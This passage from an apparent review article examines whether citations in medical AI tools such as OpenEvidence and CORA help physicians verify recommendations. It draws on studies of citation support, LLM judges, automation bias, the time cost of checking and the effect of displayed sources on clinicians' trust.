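| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
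| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The larger models are good at quoting real sentences from a guideline but much less reliable at quoting enough to support their claims. Most often, the claim included details missing from the quotation. For example, one model gave doses for two statins and a percentage reduction in cholesterol, but quoted only a statement that the two drugs are preferred for high-risk patients and can produce large reductions. Only two of the 7,049 claims with a quotation were contradicted by it. Claude Opus 5 did worse than GPT-5.4 even among sentences of similar length, though it also wrote more long sentences, which need more evidence. Explicitly instructing the models to support every point of a claim improved most models' results but did not eliminate the problem.

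The last column is more reassuring, because it suggests that most of the larger models' claims have a basis in the guidelines. However, a physician who sees only the quotation can't tell whether a detail missing from it comes from the guideline's next paragraph or was made up by the model.

These figures don't show whether models have improved since SourceCheckup. The 37.1% for Claude Opus 5 measures whether a short quotation is sufficient on its own, whereas SourceCheckup compared statements with whole sources. The final column is closer to SourceCheckup's measure, but Zhang and colleagues wrote their questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines always contained the answer. They describe this as close to a best case, and many questions that arise on a ward have no guideline passage that answers them.

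### Whether a language model can check the citations

Both studies used language models as judges because 58,000 pairs were too many for physicians to read. Some evidence suggests that this works when the judge has the source text. According to Stanford HAI, SourceCheckup's judge agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other. In the guideline study, two of the researchers independently labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with the judge was 0.86 and 0.81, about the same as their agreement with each other (0.85).

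Judges who see only the answer do much worse. Ahmed and colleagues had three language models rate the verifiability of answers from 1 to 5. The answers came from a model working from memory, the same model with guideline text, and the researchers' own system, which attaches checked PubMed identifiers. The average scores were 4.34, 4.58 and 4.59, and the judges agreed with one another less often than chance would produce. The researchers then gave the judges a report listing which identifiers existed and what the papers were about. The scores changed to 1.38, 1.43 and 4.65, and the judges agreed closely. In the first round, they had apparently rated how well referenced the answers looked.

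The second result is less impressive than the size of the change suggests, because the report came close to giving the judges the score. The answers based on guideline text were bound to do badly, because the model had received that text without any PubMed identifiers to cite. The three judges were also older or smaller models. Even so, the first round shows that a second chatbot can't verify a reference from the first chatbot's answer alone, and a hospital could easily make the mistake of relying on such a check.

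### Sources about different patients

A source can support a claim about patients who differ from the one the physician is treating. In ovarian cancer, a trial may show that the drug olaparib delays progression when women take it after a relapse. This does not establish a benefit for a woman who has just responded to her first course of chemotherapy. Similarly, OpenEvidence's references on cervical screening are mostly American and may not apply to patients of the physician in Toronto.

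Models can recognise this mismatch when the claim specifies the patients. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) included the olaparib case and two others like it in a test of how models weigh medical evidence. GPT-5.5 disregarded the result from the wrong patients in all five attempts at each case. But a physician's question may leave out the detail that matters, such as the number of previous treatments, and then neither the model nor an automatic check of the claim against its source can find the mismatch. The physician can find it, but only by reading in the paper who was in the trial.

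### Several papers from one trial

A long reference list can exaggerate how much evidence there is, because a large trial often produces a main report followed by papers on subgroups, side effects and longer follow-up. If a physician starts with even odds that a drug works, and each independent trial triples those odds, one trial raises the probability to 75% and two raise it to 90%. If she mistakes a second paper from the first trial for a new trial, she will be 90% sure on evidence that justifies little more than 75%.

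Krishna and colleagues tested whether language models mistake a second paper from the same trial for independent evidence. In one case, the claim was that erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines, and the initial evidence was the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The researchers then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE. When they asked GPT-5.5 directly which of these two papers was independent, it chose correctly in all ten attempts, as it did in cases about asthma and kidney disease. But when they asked it, in separate requests, to assess the evidence as a whole, it labelled the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts at each case. It did not make this error with exact copies of a passage.

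Grouping the papers by trial and telling GPT-5.5 to combine the evidence that way reduced its errors in two later cases from four in five attempts to none, and it still gave credit to the independent trials. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error every time even with the grouping. The researchers chose the cases by hand, and repeated attempts at the same case measure only a model's consistency, so the study doesn't show how common the error is in answers to physicians. It also tested how models check claims, not how they write cited answers.

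### Outdated and weak evidence

A recommendation may match its source exactly and still be out of date. The guidelines in the study by Zhang and colleagues include a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease and a 2026 guideline on cholesterol. A system that retrieves statin advice from the 2019 guideline can quote it accurately but miss any later changes. Models also differ in how recent their sources are. In a small test of older models described in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, Gemini 2.5 Flash cited mostly guidelines from 2021–2022, while GPT-4o's were from 2022–2023. DeepSeek-R1 cited the most recent sources, but one of its references was fabricated.

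Ordinary numbered references also don't show how strong the evidence for each statement is. The system that Ahmed and colleagues built grades each statement to show this. In its timeline for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, it gives the top grade to the statement that boys of three to five begin to use their hands to push themselves up from the floor, because curated references and separate literature agree on it. It gives the lowest grade to the statement that they lose the ability to walk at around 11, because that rests on a single source. The system gave the lowest grade to 89.2% of all the evidence it retrieved.

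A model can also make evidence seem stronger than it is, for example by turning "should" into "must" or an association into a cause. Among the 401 claims that Claude Opus 5 failed to support fully, Zhang and colleagues found 40 that were stated too strongly and five that turned an association into a cause. A model can leave out opposing evidence, too. For example, vitamin D with calcium reduced falls among older adults in one study, but a trial of a large annual dose found more falls. An answer that cites only the first study is misleading about vitamin D, even if it describes that study accurately.

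### Good sources and good answers

Well-sourced answers are not necessarily better. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues compared two clinical tools that cite sources, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025). They used 500 medical licensing exam questions from MedQA and 500 questions from HealthBench, which scores answers against criteria written by physicians.

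| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

The clinical tools scored close to the general models on exam questions but far behind them on HealthBench, especially in completeness, communication and attention to context. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that retrieval may worsen a model's answers when it brings in the wrong material, though they could not inspect either product to check this. GPT-4.1, which graded the answers, comes from the same company as the top scorer, GPT-5.

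Nature Medicine published a later version on 12 June 2026, with newer general models. Spichak writes in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a news report on the dispute, that peer reviewers had pointed out that general models may have seen the benchmark answers in training. The researchers responded by adding 100 questions based on real physicians' queries. For each question, three physicians from a panel of 12 ranked the answers on correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written each one. The general models came out ahead again. Two outside experts considered this comparison the most convincing part of the study, though one noted that an overall ranking favours fluent, conversational writing.

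OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, objecting to the benchmarks and alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that it had refused. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, and said there was no rigorous clinical standard for a right answer. The senior researcher, Eric Oermann, stands by the study and told Spichak that the team had disclosed its relevant interests. The preprint lists his equity in three companies and his consulting for Google, which makes Gemini.

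Feng and colleagues later found the opposite in a preprint, with OpenEvidence ahead of the general models. Its authors are not affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers. The ranking remains unsettled because the results conflict and there are competing interests on both sides. The criteria in the Nature Medicine study also didn't include whether the cited sources supported the answers, so a general model could win without any usable citations.

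A physician learns little from checking sources if wrong recommendations are almost as well supported as right ones. Suppose the software is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its sources fully support 75% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones. A physician who checks every source perfectly will find full support in 72 cases, and the recommendation will be right in 60 of them, or 83%. In the 28 cases without full support, it will still be right in 20, or 71%. Neither figure is far from the 80% she could have assumed without checking. If the sources fully supported only 10% of the wrong recommendations, the two figures would be 97% and 53%, and checking would be well worth her time. Zhang and colleagues measured support but not correctness, and Vishwanath and colleagues scored answers without checking their sources, so neither study can show which case is closer to reality.

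## Whether physicians open and check the sources

A well-chosen source can help a physician catch a wrong recommendation only if she opens it. Checking takes time, and in a busy clinic she may have only a few minutes for each patient.

### The work of checking an answer

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) use the term *verification complexity* to mean how hard it is to check whether automated advice is right. A physician can confirm an allergy by reading one line of the chart, but to confirm a diagnosis she may have to weigh symptoms, test results and several alternatives, which can take as much work as making the diagnosis herself. Lyell and Coiera reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, and found automation bias even in people doing a single task, typically a diagnostic one that was hard to verify. Researchers in fields such as aviation had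 mostly expected it in people doing several tasks at once.

In an experiment led by Lyell, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed prescribing errors that the software had failed to flag and acted on incorrect alerts. Harder tasks and interruptions did not make either mistake more common. The researchers conclude that clinicians need to verify the software's advice to know when it is correct, and that attempts to help them do so had achieved little.

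Finding a source can be slow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave references such as "Wolfe et al., 2016", for which PubMed returned over 600 results, and Ahmed and colleagues estimate that tracing one takes about two to five minutes per claim. A direct link removes that search, but the physician still has to find the relevant passage. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman describe the same problem with AI summaries of medical records, where a clinician given a citation to a whole document has to search through long notes. Without citations, checking can take much longer. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, most of the models gave no references, and researchers spent between 10 minutes and an hour per review evaluating and fact-checking the answers.

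### When a source makes checking cheaper

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify an answer with less effort than working it out themselves. For example, if an AI says only that a maze has a route to the exit, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it quickly and save their effort for the mazes where the AI failed.

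To support the theory, Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI and people working alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three a recommendation with a confidence score was enough, without any explanation. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing the studies' results. Their standard is also strict, since a display could improve physicians' decisions without making them better than the AI's.

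In theory, cited sources should help most with factual questions. Fok and Weld count a quoted passage from a trusted source among the few explanations that can settle a question. If the software gives a drug's maximum daily dose, a physician can confirm it by reading one sentence of the official label.

A choice between treatments is harder to verify. In another version of the maze, the AI has to pick the nearest of three exits. Drawing the route to its chosen exit doesn't show that the other two are further away, so Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit only if they saw the shortest route to each exit. Similarly, a trial in which a drug beat placebo can confirm that the drug works, but not that it is the best choice for a particular patient.

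A recommendation can be right even if its source doesn't support it, so a physician who checks the source and finds no support may still not know whether to follow the advice. The physician then has to research the question from the beginning and has saved no time.

### When a check is worth the time

A physician who can't check everything could open a source whenever

chance of error × chance of catching it × harm > cost of the time

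The second term covers only errors the physician would have missed without the check. Harm and time need a common unit, such as the minutes of work she would give up to prevent the error. In the invented examples below, every answer has a 10% chance of being wrong.

| Check | Chance of catching an error | Harm from the error | Expected benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a guideline on a cough remedy | 50% | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
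| Open a guideline on an antibiotic dose in kidney disease | 50% | 600 minutes | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Open a trial report on an unfamiliar cancer drug | 4% | 600 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Phone an oncologist about the same cancer drug | 80% | 600 minutes | 48 minutes | 10 minutes |

Suppose a physician sees 20 patients in an afternoon and asks the software ten questions. Opening a source for every answer would take half an hour, the length of two 15-minute appointments. If one of the ten answers is wrong and she has a 50% chance of catching the error, she would catch one error every two afternoons, in an hour of checking. Opening sources only for the serious questions would keep most of the benefit and take much less time.

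A mistake about the cancer drug would be as harmful as one about the antibiotic, but the physician doesn't know the field well enough to notice a problem in the trial report. Calling a colleague takes longer but is a much better use of her time.

A physician's chance of catching an error also depends on what she looks for. Lotan and colleagues confirmed no fabricated references in OpenEvidence's answers, so a physician who checks only that the cited paper exists is looking for an error that almost never occurs. Reading the source might even make her less likely to catch an error. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians' resistance to wrong answers fell from 92% to 34.8% when the citations seemed to support those answers.

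Checking becomes less worthwhile as software improves. If the error rate in the example falls from 10% to 1%, the expected benefit of checking the antibiotic dose falls from 30 minutes to three, barely enough to justify the time it takes. Fewer patients receive wrong advice, but a physician who follows the rule will open fewer sources and catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

Skipping a check can therefore be reasonable even when the advice turns out to be wrong. RAIR and RSR don't account for this, because they score each decision by whether the advice was correct. Fok and Weld object to this standard, using the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. They argue that the person, if uncertain, should follow the AI, even in the rare case where it is wrong. They prefer to define reliance as appropriate when a person follows the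 AI in cases where they should expect it to do better than they would.

Physicians may check less than the rule recommends, because they spend the three minutes while the patient bears most of the harm from a missed error. They also have to guess the chance of error, and using the software may lead them to underestimate it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a chatbot. With the chatbot, they felt more confident and reported less mental effort, even in cases where they had changed a right answer to a wrong one. The article also cites evidence that automation bias is especially strong under time pressure and in ambiguous or rare cases.

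### Questions outside the physician's specialty

Physicians often ask about fields where they are less able to judge the answer. Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues published the first large study of this in JAMA on 15 October 2026. They analysed 271 million queries that 952,008 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly active users grew from 355 to 703,265 over that period. Physicians asked more than 42 million questions in October 2026, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), so use has probably grown since.

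Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% of physicians' queries concerned clinical decisions. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of physicians' queries, and diagnosis 13.9%. Many of the treatment questions involved choosing between options, which a single source often cannot settle.

Arab 48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026) reports that the share of queries outside the physician's own specialty ranged from 35% among oncologists and haematologists to 88% among emergency physicians. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* gives figures of about 70% for surgeons and 73% for anaesthesiologists. The figure for emergency physicians may overstate how often they asked about unfamiliar subjects, because they treat all kinds of illness. A question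 about a heart attack, for example, could count as cardiology even though it is routine work for them.

Fok and Weld point out that people can verify an answer only if they know enough to recognise a correct one. A surgeon who asks about diabetes, for example, can read the cited guideline but may not know that a newer one exists or that specialists disagree with it. However, physicians' questions outside their specialties were mostly requests for information about diseases and medications, while their questions within their specialties were mostly searches for studies and guidelines. Some of the questions outside their specialties, such as what the standard dose of a drug is, may therefore be easy to check.

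Less experienced clinicians used OpenEvidence more. Those with under ten years in practice sent 43.4 queries a month each, compared with 29.9 for those with 20 years or more. Physicians within a decade of graduating from medical school sent 61.8% of physicians' queries. If experience helps physicians notice wrong advice, as some studies suggest, much of the use comes from people who need the sources more.

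Three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the de-identified data but didn't fund the research. These ties would matter more if the study had judged the quality of the answers, but outsiders still have to rely on the company for the counts. Harvard Medical School notes that the study covers how many doctors use AI and what they use it for, but not how it affects patients.

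### How often physicians open references

Physicians who used OpenEvidence sent an average of 37.1 queries a month, too many to realistically read every reference. Lotan and colleagues found 33 references per answer, which would come to about 1,200 references a month, or more than 60 hours of work at three minutes each. Opening one reference per answer would take a little under two hours a month.

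There appears to be no public log of how often physicians open the references in answers from OpenEvidence or similar tools. The best available substitute is *When patrons “click” with the library’s literature searches*, which reports how often a medical library's patrons clicked links in the literature searches its librarians prepared for them. Patrons clicked only 1,078 of 10,381 links to scholarly papers (10%). They clicked more often on links to summaries written for quick reference, including 33 of 88 links (38%) to UpToDate.

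These figures may not apply to AI answers. The patrons had asked for a literature search, so they had more reason to open papers than a physician who already has an answer on the screen. The percentage of references opened is also a poor measure of whether anyone checked the sources. If an answer had 33 references and a physician opened only the three that mattered, she would have opened just 9% of them.

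Older research suggests that time limits how much physicians look up. *Clinical Questions Raised by Clinicians at the Point of Care* (Del Fiol, Workman and Gorman, 2014) reviewed observational studies and found that clinicians raised about one question for every two patients and tried to answer only about half of them. Lack of time was one of the main reasons they didn't pursue the rest. A tool that answers in seconds may lead clinicians to pursue more questions, but it doesn't give them more time to check the answers.

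Clinicians' own accounts of their checking are more encouraging. Kassel Galaty, an emergency physician, told NBC News, "I usually click through to the referenced papers", according to Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*. *AI healthcare research explores clinical decision support trust and future care* reports that in a survey by EBSCO, which sells the clinical reference tool DynaMed, more than half of nurse practitioners said they manually verify AI guidance 26–50% of the time, which leaves at least half of it unverified. Both are self-reports, and people may be more likely to remember the times they checked than the times they didn't. "Verify" could also mean asking a colleague or comparing the advice with the chart.

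### Where physicians look when advice is unsafe

Researchers at Imperial College London used eye-tracking glasses to avoid relying on self-reports. Each of 38 intensive-care physicians treated six simulated patients with sepsis in a room with a mannequin, a chart, a vital-signs monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. The physicians chose doses of fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their choice. The researchers invented the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe, with doses far too high or too low. Beside each recommendation, the screen showed four model explanations, including a list of influential patient features and the predicted effect on mortality, but no cited sources.

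Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed the 19 physicians whose gaze the equipment could track. On average, they looked at the AI screen 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that physicians turn to explanations when advice looks suspicious, but it was too small to rule this out.

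The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations. Similarly, a physician may sincerely value references without reading many of them.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports how all 38 physicians answered when asked whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. The physicians said they would for 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations because it also counts physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

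The physicians rejected most of the unsafe advice, though they looked at the chart and monitor no more than they did after safe advice. They had just examined the patient and chosen a dose themselves, so they probably recognised the extreme doses from what they already knew. A subtler mistake, or one outside their specialty, would be harder to catch this way. Physicians wanted a second opinion from a colleague in 40% of cases before seeing any advice and in 57% after seeing unsafe advice. The experiment put no time pressure on them, and a senior colleague may be harder to reach during a busy shift.

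### Trials of whole systems

Trials of earlier decision support systems give little evidence that citing research made the systems work. *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 70 trials and found that 68% of the systems significantly improved practice. Four features independently predicted success: the advice appeared automatically in the clinician's workflow, it came at the time and place of the decision, it recommended an action, and a computer generated it. Justifying the advice with research evidence was not among them. Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 improved practice.

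Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013) analysed 162 randomised trials in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*. Systems were more likely to succeed if they advised patients as well as clinicians, or if they required clinicians to give a reason for overriding a recommendation. Trials run by a system's own developers were also more likely to report success. The analysis did not find that citing research predicted success.

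Both reviews could have missed a modest effect of citations, because the trials compared whole systems that differed in many ways. The trials also mostly tested whether clinicians did more of what the system recommended, assuming its recommendations were good. Requiring clinicians to give a reason for every override could also make them follow wrong advice more often, which these trials were not designed to detect.

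Studies of current products have a similar limitation. NOHARM, a study led by physicians from Stanford and Harvard, included a randomised experiment with 101 American physicians in which one group could use any tool. That group used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of its responses and all other external chatbots combined in 19.8%, according to a press release from OpenEvidence (2026), so it used no external chatbot in at least 57.9%. The company attributes OpenEvidence's share to trust in its cited answers. But physicians may also choose it because it is free, fast or familiar, and the figures don't show whether they opened any references.

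*OpenEvidence safety and comparative efficacy of four LLMs in clinical practice* describes a registered trial at Cambridge Health Alliance, a public health system near Boston, that tests whether resident physicians can use OpenEvidence safely and whether their resulting decisions are clinically appropriate. Such a trial can help a hospital decide whether to allow a product, but any improvement in the residents' decisions could come from the model, the search system or the references. To isolate the effect of the references, researchers would have to show physicians the same answers with and without references, include some wrong answers, and record which sources the physicians open.

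## How displayed sources change trust and decisions

Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems*, found that clinicians often turn to the research literature to validate a colleague's suggestion. To help clinicians check an AI's suggestions the same way, the researchers built a prototype that uses GPT-3, an early large language model, to find published evidence on whether a suggestion is sound and whether it applies to the patient. Clinicians from three disease areas tried the prototype, and the researchers thought the approach promising, but they did not measure whether it made decisions more accurate.

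Software may not deserve the same credit as a colleague for citing research, because a language model can attach a citation to almost any answer. A physician who mentions a trial in conversation has usually read it and can answer questions about it.

### Trust in answers with sources

One way to make sources easier to check is to attach them to single claims. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes software that splits an answer into "atomic facts", the smallest statements that someone can verify on their own. An example is the statement that trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer. The software works in five steps:

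1. It writes an answer from guideline passages.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, typically about seven.
3. It searches for new passages on each fact and labels the fact true or false.
4. It rewrites the false facts and checks them again, up to three times.
5. It rewrites the whole answer using the corrected facts.

The software links each fact to a guideline passage, so a physician can trace it. The developers tried the method on 40 real cases from a tumour board, a meeting at which specialists plan cancer treatment. It improved half of the answers and made 7.5% of them worse. Patients would benefit from this gain in quality even if no physician looked at a source. But the software caught only 46% of the false facts in those cases and passed the rest as true. On a separate set of test questions, the passage it ranked first was the correct one for only 75% of facts.

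Adams, Marx and colleagues tested this type of display in a randomised trial, *Atomic fact-checking increases clinician trust in large language model recommendations for oncology decision support* (2026), in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings. Showing the recommendation as separate claims linked to guidelines raised the share of clinicians who expressed trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. The effect was 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional explanations. Six of the trial's eleven authors had also helped develop the method.

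The trial's main results do not separate correct recommendations from incorrect ones, so they don't show whether clinicians placed the extra trust in correct advice. Suppose the software is right in 80 of 100 cases and the display raises trust equally for right and wrong advice. Clinicians would then trust about 53 right recommendations instead of 22, and 13 wrong ones instead of 5. The share of trusted recommendations that are right would still be 80%, so clinicians would be no better at choosing which ones to trust. Because the software misses some false facts, a few wrong claims would also appear with a guideline link.

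*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution*, a trial with 30 urologists, compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that shows a preview of each source's text. The urologists judged UroBot's sources verifiable in 84% of cases and ChatGPT's in 35%, and they trusted UroBot more. But they also judged 73% of UroBot's recommendations correct, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. They may have preferred UroBot because its answers were better, and might have preferred it even without sources.

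*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared trust with correctness case by case. Three physicians in the United States reviewed 315 exam-style cases with images. They saw answers from OpenAI's o3 model with tools for searching the literature, analysing images and calculating clinical scores, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o. In one case, a young woman with poorly controlled asthma had a very fast heartbeat. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. With tools, it found a guideline that warned against adenosine in asthma and recommended verapamil, the correct answer.

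The physicians preferred the reasoning of o3 with tools in 265 cases (84.1%). In 119 of these, they preferred it mainly because it cited literature or guidelines. They rejected the reasoning in 50 cases, including 15 in which the model had found evidence but misapplied it.

The physicians also ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. A language model scored the answers and judged o3 with tools to be right in 110 cases and wrong in 205. The physicians ranked o3's answer with tools first in 105 of the 110 cases and 49 of the 205. Yan and colleagues call the 49 cases over-reliance, but the physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong. They never made treatment decisions, so ranking an answer first doesn't mean they would have followed it. The forced ranking also affects the paper's finding that physicians "distrusted" over half of the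 correct answers from o3 without tools, because when both versions of o3 were right, they couldn't both rank first.

The rankings followed correctness closely, which is encouraging, but the physicians may have recognised the right answers from their own knowledge. o3 with tools was also right more often than o3 without them, so the study cannot show how much the visible sources contributed to the rankings.

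In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) assigned citations at random to separate their effect on trust from that of answer quality. Each of 303 members of the public asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one citation or five. The citations appeared as numbers, and hovering over a number showed its web address. Some participants got addresses from a Google search for the text of the answer. Others got addresses retrieved for earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the moon might cite a page about taxes.

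Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and unless they hovered, the screen looked the same whether the citations were random or relevant. The researchers searched for the relevant citations after the chatbot had written its answers, so the answers were not based on them.

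Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but checking may not have been the cause. People are more likely to check an answer they already doubt, as Ding and colleagues expected when they designed the study. When participants checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test of whether citations raise trust is also less certain than it looks, because it treats about 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent.

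Participants in this experiment mostly placed their extra trust in citations that nobody had looked at. Physicians might use sources better if they read them, because they know more about medicine than the public knows about the questions it asks a chatbot.

### What physicians did after seeing the sources

Chanda and colleagues required physicians to judge every source before making a final decision. Their system, CORA, searches 72 European dermatology guidelines and a standard textbook. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. For each question, physicians first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer.

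CORA gave no written reason for its choice, so the passages were the only justification on the screen. The researchers had software highlight the relevant sentences, and they left out questions with more than five cited passages. They estimated that the session would take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question. They did not mention in the invitation that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

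Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct the full table:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Cases | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
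| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All cases | | 736 | 608 |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), so the physicians would have gained another five percentage points by copying it every time. They missed 61 chances to correct a mistake by rejecting right advice, and abandoned 17 right answers by accepting wrong advice. Rejecting good advice therefore lost them more correct answers than the false reliance named in the paper's title. The missed corrections would outweigh the abandoned right answers even if each abandoned answer counted twice.

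Seeing CORA's answers and sources raised physicians' accuracy by about 16 points when CORA was right and lowered it by about 18 points when it was wrong. If physicians kept responding this way, the break-even formula implies that CORA would improve their average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 53% of the time. This threshold applies to the advice and sources together, because the 16- and 18-point changes are relative to physicians working alone.

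CORA had a comfortable margin on these questions, but the margin could be much smaller on new or unusual cases. Chanda and colleagues also tested the software, without physicians, on questions from case reports published since the start of 2025. Llama 4 Scout, the language model used in the physician study, answered 62.2% correctly with CORA's search system. If physicians reacted to right and wrong advice as they did in the study, their average gain would shrink from 12 points to three. This estimate is rough because the new questions required free-text answers, and physicians working alone would probably find them harder too.

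Wrong advice accounts for 17 of the 23 abandoned right answers, and these 17 are the cases that lower RSR. In the other six, the physician changed her right answer even though CORA agreed with it. The reported percentages imply that in four of these six cases she had just rated at least one passage as supporting the answer she gave up. These changes may have been slips, or the physician may have found something in a passage that made her reconsider. They happened in six of 473 cases (1.3%), far too rarely to explain the 17 answers abandoned in the 48 cases where CORA contradicted a right answer.

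Chanda and colleagues note that every physician answered first without help and then with it, so some of the improvement might have come from a second look at the question. But the table shows 44 cases where the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, and no physician reached the right answer at the second attempt in any of them. A second look apparently did little without correct advice, although these questions may have been unusually hard, and CORA's wrong answer may have distracted physicians from the right one.

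### How decisions differed with perceived support

Physicians changed their answers much more often when they thought at least one passage supported CORA. The table below shows this split for cases in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first. The last column is the sum of RAIR and RSR, where 100% again means that physicians switched to right and wrong advice equally often.

| Physician's rating of the sources | RAIR | RSR | Total |
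|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 111.7% |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 126.0% |
| All | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 128.9% |

When physicians saw supporting evidence, they adopted correct advice in 77% of cases and gave up their own correct answer for wrong advice in 65%. Once they had accepted a source, they were therefore only slightly more likely to follow correct advice than wrong advice. Without supporting evidence, they rarely followed wrong advice but also rejected two-thirds of the correct advice.

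The physicians' ratings of support helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The published figures imply that physicians saw support for 522 of CORA's 644 right answers (81%) and for 46 of its 92 wrong ones (50%). CORA was right in 92% of the cases where they saw support and in 73% of those where they didn't. A physician who knew that CORA was right 87.5% of the time overall could therefore have adjusted her confidence somewhat after reading the passages. But seeing support didn't guarantee that an answer was right, since physicians also saw it for half of the wrong answers.

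Audits of citations had not shown whether wrong recommendations come with weaker support than right ones. With CORA, wrong answers had apparent support less often than right ones, but still very often. Physicians judged the support themselves, and an expert who studied the passages at length might have found a bigger or smaller difference.

Physicians also treated missing support as a stronger warning than it was. Among the 75 disagreements in which they saw no support and one side was right, CORA was right in 50 and the physician in 25. Physicians finished with the right answer in 40 of these cases, but would have had 50 if they had always switched to CORA's answer. They couldn't have known this, because the researchers gave them no feedback on CORA's accuracy. Their 92% resistance to wrong advice therefore reflects general caution as well as good judgment.

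### Whether perceived support caused the switching

Chanda and colleagues conclude that perceived support predicted whether physicians deferred to CORA. This does not establish that the sources made them defer, because the researchers did not randomly assign physicians to see supportive passages. The physicians also rated the passages themselves, after learning CORA's answer and just before making their final decisions.

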